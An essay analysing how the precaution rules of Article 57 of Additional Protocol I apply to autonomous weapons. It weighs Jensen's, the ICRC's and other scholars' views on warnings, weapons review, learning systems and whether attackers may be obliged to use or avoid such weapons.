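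The ICRC argues partly that humans must make the legal assessments and can make them only before activation. Jensen denies that humans must make them, so this argument will not persuade him. The ICRC's comparison with landmines depends less on that premise. Under a CCW protocol amended in 1996, several of the rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays a mine, although it may explode much later. Wood defends autonomous weapons but holds a similar view of timing, on which the weapon only executes a process after deployment and the humans who deployed it are the ones who act.

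Whether a strike is lawful can depend on what the user must assess at activation. Suppose that a bus with 30 people aboard stops beside the radar for two minutes in every hour, and that a strike would kill them all. A strike at a random moment has a one in thirty chance of hitting the bus, so the expected toll is one death. A commander might reasonably judge that proportionate to destroying the radar. But the ICRC requires that *any* possible strike be lawful, and one that kills 30 people may well not be. The treaty prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, which leaves some room for the commander's calculation. If the bus keeps to a timetable, though, the commander has no good excuse for leaving the timing of the strike to chance.

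Once the munition is in the air, Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel the attack when it "becomes apparent" that it would be unlawful. In the example this never becomes apparent to anyone, because the munition cannot detect the bus and its operators are not watching. Read on its own, the provision would give attackers a reason to fit fewer sensors. The ICRC avoids this result by holding that attackers must keep gathering information during the attack as far as feasible. It also says that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. It wants designs that let a human monitor the weapon and switch it off in time or, failing that, a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism.

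A briefing by the Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of humanitarian law, goes further. It calls for active human control over each attack, either continuous or at frequent intervals, and for limits in time and space that let people notice changes and adjust.

A system that keeps checking after launch, as Jensen describes, could protect the passengers better than a missile or a tired operator. A munition with a camera could detect the bus, circle until it left and then strike. But this protection depends on the munition recognising the bus every time, including in bad weather and when the enemy is trying to deceive it.

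### The duty Jensen leaves out

Jensen skips the duty to warn civilians in Article 57(2)(c). He goes from the duty to cancel an attack straight to Article 57(3), which he calls the last provision likely to affect autonomous weapons.

The omission matters because warnings are hard to give when a weapon finds its own targets. The ICRC is concerned that using such a weapon could make an effective warning impossible. In the example, the air force does not know which radar the munition will strike, or when, so it cannot tell the bus company which stop to avoid. The ICRC says the rules on precautions may require the attacker to use another feasible weapon if it would allow a warning and so reduce civilian harm.

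Jensen could have answered that the duty to warn does not apply when circumstances do not permit a warning. If the air force warned that radar-hunting munitions were on their way, the crews would switch their radars off and the munitions would find nothing. The air force could still issue a general warning to stay away from military radars during the war, which would reveal little about any particular attack. But that warning probably would not be "effective" for a bus driver who does not know there is a radar behind the trees.

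### Weapons review and systems that learn

Jensen leaves the practical question to weapons review at nearly every step. Reviewers must make sure that the weapon can distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, apply the rule on means and methods, and break off an attack. He concludes that the precautions do not rule out autonomous weapons, but this holds only if states subject the weapons to "rigorous" review. He concedes that states do not always meet their duty to review weapons, yet he proposes no remedy for weapons that reach the battlefield unreviewed.

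Even a rigorous review settles only some of the questions, because reviewers examine a weapon in its normal or expected circumstances of use, months or years before any particular attack. They could find that the munition reliably distinguishes one kind of radar from another, and could forbid its use near towns. They could not know about the bus or how much the radar would matter that afternoon, so the commander has to judge those things.

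For weapons that "change, adapt, or 'learn' on the battlefield", Jensen adds follow-up reviews, and his conclusion describes a process that continually examines the system's learning. Reviewers can test each new version before use if engineers update the system between missions, but they cannot examine a change that a munition makes to its own targeting in mid-flight, shortly before it strikes. The ICRC agrees that a change affecting how a weapon selects or attacks targets requires a new review, but it does not think reviews are enough. A reviewer has to be able to predict and explain what the weapon will do, and systems that learn are often hard to predict.

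The ICRC therefore concludes that a weapon is likely to be indiscriminate by nature if its learning changes its behaviour after an attack starts in ways the user did not foresee. Customary law bans indiscriminate weapons because users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC compares using a weapon one cannot understand or predict to firing blind.

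Wood objects that the principle of distinction regulates uses of weapons more than the weapons themselves. A large bomb cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, so the people who drop it are legally responsible for choosing a suitable target. For Wood, the lawful use of an autonomous weapon depends on whether it is "predictable enough" for the particular mission, so a less predictable weapon will have fewer lawful uses. Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, reached the compatible conclusion in a 2018 chapter on feasible precautions that the concerns are valid but the use of autonomous weapons will probably be lawful in many circumstances.

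Wood's argument works well against a blanket ban on autonomous weapons because it explains why the same radar-hunting weapon could be lawful over open sea and unlawful over a suburb. It is less effective against the ICRC's narrower claim about learning. As Wood acknowledges, the treaty also prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a military objective, so a weapon's characteristics can sometimes determine whether an attack is lawful. Wood also sets aside systems whose learning would eventually make them unpredictable to the people deploying them, which are the systems that worry the ICRC most. A commander who does not know how a weapon will behave by the fourth hour cannot judge whether it is predictable enough for a six-hour mission.

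## Could the law oblige an attacker to use an autonomous weapon?

Jensen never says that the law obliges an attacker to use an autonomous weapon. In his 2020 article, he writes that the requirements of Article 57(3), the rule on choosing between targets, "strongly argue for the presence of autonomous weapons systems on the battlefield". He adds that these weapons may significantly help attackers comply with the rule, to the extent that they live up to expectations. His 2018 post on an ICRC blog comes closer to suggesting a duty. He writes that if autonomous weapons could spare more civilian lives, "some will even argue" that states must develop them, but he does not say whether he agrees.

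In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller conclude that states with autonomous weapons "will be legally required" to choose between machines and soldiers according to which is more likely to comply with the law. They base this duty on Article 57(2)(a)(ii), the rule on means and methods, which Jensen does not use for this purpose. The duty they describe could also require an attacker to send soldiers instead of machines.

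### The reasons for preferring machines

Jensen supports his claim about Article 57(3) mostly with the work of other scholars. The law professor Ashley Deeks writes that armies are drawn to AI partly because it can help them manage uncertainty. Soldiers in a city must work out whether a person is holding a video camera or a rocket launcher, or why a market is unusually empty. AI tools can classify objects, spot anomalies and make predictions with a stated level of confidence. Jensen adds that these tools could help commanders work out which targets they could attack with the least danger to civilians.

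This is a good argument for giving commanders better information, but they can use that information without handing over the decision to attack. Deeks has in mind algorithms that "produce recommendations", which someone must accept or reject. An army could get the same benefits from a decision-support system, which the ICRC does not count as an autonomous weapon.

Charles Trumbull's reasons concern the weapon itself. Machines have more endurance than people, and they do not get frightened, bored or angry, or seek revenge for a dead comrade. Jensen infers that they can stay over an area for longer, gather more intelligence and select targets more carefully. This is a considerable advantage over an infantryman under fire, but a smaller one over a remotely piloted drone, whose crew sits in safety and can work in shifts. Markham and Schmitt (2013), in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed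 Conflict*, note that armed drones can already watch a target for long periods and strike when the danger to civilians is lowest. An autonomous weapon has its clearest advantage where the enemy can jam the link to the pilot.

Kurosaki argues that the law cannot strictly demand that soldiers sacrifice their lives to protect civilians, whereas an army can expose a machine to destruction. Of these reasons, this one bears most directly on Article 57(3). Markham and Schmitt imagine two targets of equal military value, one heavily defended but far from civilians and the other lightly defended but close to civilian buildings. They think the attacker need not choose the heavily defended one. But if the attacker can send machines, most of the risk to its own people disappears, and so does the main excuse for attacking near the civilians. The attacker could still consider the loss of the machines and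 the chance that none would get through. Uncrewed weapons could therefore make Article 57(3) more demanding, whether a computer or a distant pilot selects the target.

Jensen also describes autonomous systems in general as learning systems, and infers that they will continually get better at assessing battlefield data accurately. That description is too broad because, as the ICRC points out, an autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence. Even a system that learns from experience won't necessarily improve, because it needs information about its mistakes. In 2018 Jensen cited the success of machine learning at complex games, but a chess program receives the result of every game, while a munition that destroys a truck may never receive any information about who was inside. If its developers record every such strike as a success, further training will reinforce its mistakes. The enemy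 will also change its vehicles and tactics to deceive the weapon.

Trabucco and Heller make the more defensible claim that the technology will improve while soldiers' cognitive limits will persist. Their claim is about successive generations of weapons, which engineers can test before armies use them, and the rapid progress of AI since 2020 makes it more plausible. But an attacker has to take precautions with the weapons available at the time, so the prospect of a more accurate weapon can justify research without making the current one the safer choice.

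### A rule about targets and a rule about weapons

Article 57(3) compares only targets, so it does not determine whether the weapon should be autonomous. The commander who must choose between a railway station and the open line could make the right choice with a map and then send an ordinary aircraft. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, apply the rule to an autonomous weapon. An attacker may not send it against electrical substations if attacking the transmission lines is feasible, would achieve the same purpose and would endanger civilians less.

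Article 57(2)(a)(ii) calls for a comparison of weapons and tactics. Jensen treats it only as a condition that autonomous weapons must meet, whereas Schmitt and Thurnher call it "the key to the controversy". On their reading, an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would probably cause less civilian harm. They make an exception where the human-controlled weapon would lower the chance of success or put its operator at significant risk.

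Schmitt and Thurnher also describe cases in which the autonomous weapon might be less harmful because it has more precise sensors, carries non-lethal weapons that the available crewed systems lack, or makes better decisions in a very dangerous or fast-changing situation. They use these cases to argue against a ban and do not spell out a duty to use such weapons, but their reasoning implies one. If the rule forbids the more harmful of two equally practical weapons, it must sometimes forbid the human-controlled one.

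Article 57(2)(a)(ii) would also give Jensen a wider legal basis, since the United States does not accept Article 57(3) as customary law.

### What the debate about precision bombs implies

Lawyers have argued over a similar question about guided bombs since the 1990s. Markham and Schmitt cite Danielle Infeld (1992) and Stuart Belt (2000) for the claim that an attacker must use precision munitions whenever they are available, or at least in places such as cities. Markham and Schmitt reject this claim because the decision always depends on the context, but they accept that the law may require precision weapons in a particular attack if the attacker has them, can feasibly use them and would cause less civilian harm by doing so.

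They add that no state has to acquire such weapons, since the law lets each side fight with what it has. This counts against the view Jensen mentioned in 2018. Article 57 may sometimes oblige an army to use an autonomous weapon it already owns, but it offers no basis for a duty to develop one. It might even discourage a state from buying these weapons, because the state would then take on a duty it does not have without them.

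A commander may also hold back scarce weapons for a later operation, such as a battle in a city, where they will do more to spare civilians. Cost can matter too. Markham and Schmitt quote the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who writes that belligerents need not use expensive "smart bombs" where cheaper "dumb bombs" will do. But these excuses weaken as a technology spreads. By 2013 a kit that turned an ordinary bomb into a guided one cost about $22,000. Precision munitions accounted for 8.8 percent of attacks in the 1991 Gulf War and 68 percent in the first phase of the Iraq war in 2003. Similarly, an army with thousands of cheap autonomous drones would struggle to argue that they were too scarce to use.

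Several states have addressed the question in their military manuals, which the law professor Laurie Blank collects in *The Law of Armed Conflict – in the Dark* (2025). The American manual allows commanders to save precision munitions for other engagements. The Australian manual says that owning such weapons does not oblige a force to prefer them, even though conventional ones may cause incidental harm. The German manual also says there is no general obligation, but adds that in some situations an attacker may be unable to minimise civilian harm without them. The German position fits Article 57 best, because the article requires feasible precautions in each attack without prescribing any type of weapon.

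Blank holds that the law is the same for all parties and that a state's capabilities do not give it additional obligations. But Blank also agrees with Quéguiner that what is feasible depends on the tools at hand. These views are compatible if the same rule can require different steps depending on the equipment. Blank is mainly concerned with cases where an enemy jams or disables advanced technology. The duty to take precautions continues, but the attacker has fewer ways to fulfil it. An attacker whose autonomous weapons no longer worked could therefore use a more harmful weapon, provided the attack was still proportionate.

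Blank also warns that advanced armies have led the public to expect great precision, and that these expectations influence how people interpret the law. To show how far standards can shift, Markham and Schmitt note that half the bombs from an American B-17 in the Second World War could be expected to land more than about 3,300 feet from the aiming point, which would count as indiscriminate today. If autonomous weapons became common and were clearly safer, some uses of human-operated weapons might eventually become unlawful in the same way.

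### When the rule favours a human operator

The ICRC draws the opposite conclusion from the duty to choose less harmful means. An attacker may have to use another feasible weapon so that a person can intervene before the strike, just as it may have to do so to give a warning. Some autonomous weapons select and attack targets too quickly for anyone to intervene. By the same reasoning, an attacker choosing between two autonomous weapons may have to use the one that a person can quickly switch off.

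How much this protects civilians depends on the operator. Someone watching a dozen screens at the end of a night shift may not notice a bus in time. But where intervention works, a fair comparison of people and machines has to count the strikes that an operator starts and then calls off. A test of target recognition alone would leave them out.

### Two weapons and one target

To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition store and can use either a human-operated weapon or an autonomous one. Both are equally likely to destroy the store, and using either would put the commander's own forces at the same risk. The commander expects 3 civilian deaths with the human-operated weapon and 2 with the autonomous one, and neither number would be excessive.

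If both weapons are lawful to use there and the estimates are sound, the rule requires the autonomous weapon, because choosing it is a feasible way to reduce civilian harm. The attacker cannot justify an extra expected death by showing that the other attack is proportionate. The ICRC would first ask whether the commander could judge the lawfulness of every strike the autonomous weapon might make. If not, the weapon would not be a lawful option.

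If the commander instead expects 2 deaths with the human-operated weapon and 3 with the autonomous one, the rule requires the human-operated weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher describe this case.

Suppose that the original figures apply, but the estimate for the autonomous weapon rests on a few trials in a desert, and the true number of deaths could be anywhere from 0 to 10. The commander must look for better information if that is feasible. If there is none, the rule does not require using the autonomous weapon, because a reasonable commander could prefer the weapon whose effects are well known. If 10 deaths would be excessive, the proportionality rule might forbid using the autonomous weapon.

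Even a reliable average can hide a serious risk. If the autonomous weapon had a nine in ten chance of killing 1 civilian and a one in ten chance of killing 11, the expected number of deaths would still be 2 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11). Article 57 does not specify whether an attacker should minimise the average or avoid the worst outcome. In a single attack, a commander could defend choosing an option that always killed 3. Over ten such attacks, though, that option would kill 30 civilians, compared with an expected 20 for the autonomous weapon.

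Finally, suppose the estimates are sound but the commander has only one autonomous weapon. Using it now would save 1 life, but the commander expects it to save 8 in a city the next day. On Markham and Schmitt's view of scarce munitions, the commander may keep it for the city. The commander would have a much weaker reason to hold it back with no particular later use in mind.

### How often people and machines make mistakes

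Commanders can apply the rule this way only if they have some evidence for their estimates. Trabucco and Heller complain that nobody had systematically compared autonomous weapons with soldiers, and they describe their own comparison as "impressionistic".

Their most striking figure is that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties during the war in Afghanistan. It comes from *Redefining Human Control*, a 2018 report by Larry Lewis for CNA, an American defence research organisation. The figure probably covers only casualties caused by American or allied forces, since the victims of insurgents' roadside bombs were hardly cases of misidentification. It suggests that better identification could save many lives, but it does not show that a machine would have identified the same people correctly.

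In one such mistake from that war, also described in Lewis's report, American soldiers saw a group cutting grass with sickles in an area where the enemy had attacked before. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns. They also took the group for men because none wore headscarves, which the women were using to carry the grass. They killed one and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen.

Trabucco and Heller attribute errors like these to stress, lack of sleep, divided attention and the expectation of meeting an enemy. They cite an experiment by Witt and Brockmole (2012), in which people who held a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. Friendly fire is further evidence, since soldiers have strong reasons to avoid it. It destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War. A machine would not have been afraid of the women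 in the field, but it could still have mistaken them for men if its training data had led it to associate women with headscarves.

The evidence on machines is thinner. Trabucco and Heller point to a security scanner that identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95 percent accuracy. It scans people as they pass through a doorway or turnstile, which is much easier than identifying weapons on a battlefield. Even 95 percent accuracy would be too low for many attacks. If 10 of the 1,000 people in a market were armed, a system that correctly classified 95 percent of both the armed and the unarmed would flag 9 or 10 armed people and about 50 unarmed ones. Roughly five in six of the people it flagged would be unarmed. Trabucco and Heller accept that autonomous weapons had trouble recognising objects in dense cities and that machine judgment lagged behind human judgment. They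 suggest limiting the weapons to targets that are unquestionably lawful.

Good results in peacetime tests may not carry over to war. The ICRC argues that hacking, false signals and other enemy countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict. Their record in service is also a poor guide, because armies have mostly used them where there were no civilians. And some errors have little to do with the weapon. During the war in Afghanistan, American aircraft twice bombed ICRC warehouses by mistake. Markham and Schmitt explain that the weapons hit exactly where the crews had aimed them, and that the failure was in the process of choosing the target.

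*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) objects more broadly that nobody can directly compare a machine's reliability at a task with a human's, because reliability depends on the user and the context. This is a good reason to distrust a single accuracy score, but Article 57(2)(a)(ii) still requires commanders to compare the harm they expect from the weapons they have. They could compare each weapon together with its users in conditions like those of the planned attack, for example a drone and its crew against an autonomous weapon and the people who set its limits.

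In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules on hostilities better than humans do. Trabucco and Heller reply to ethical objections of this kind that, if the weapons do perform better, a ban would mean accepting more deaths simply because humans did the killing. A treaty ban would also remove any duty to use the weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that an attacker could then lawfully use a more harmful human-controlled weapon, as long as the attack was proportionate.
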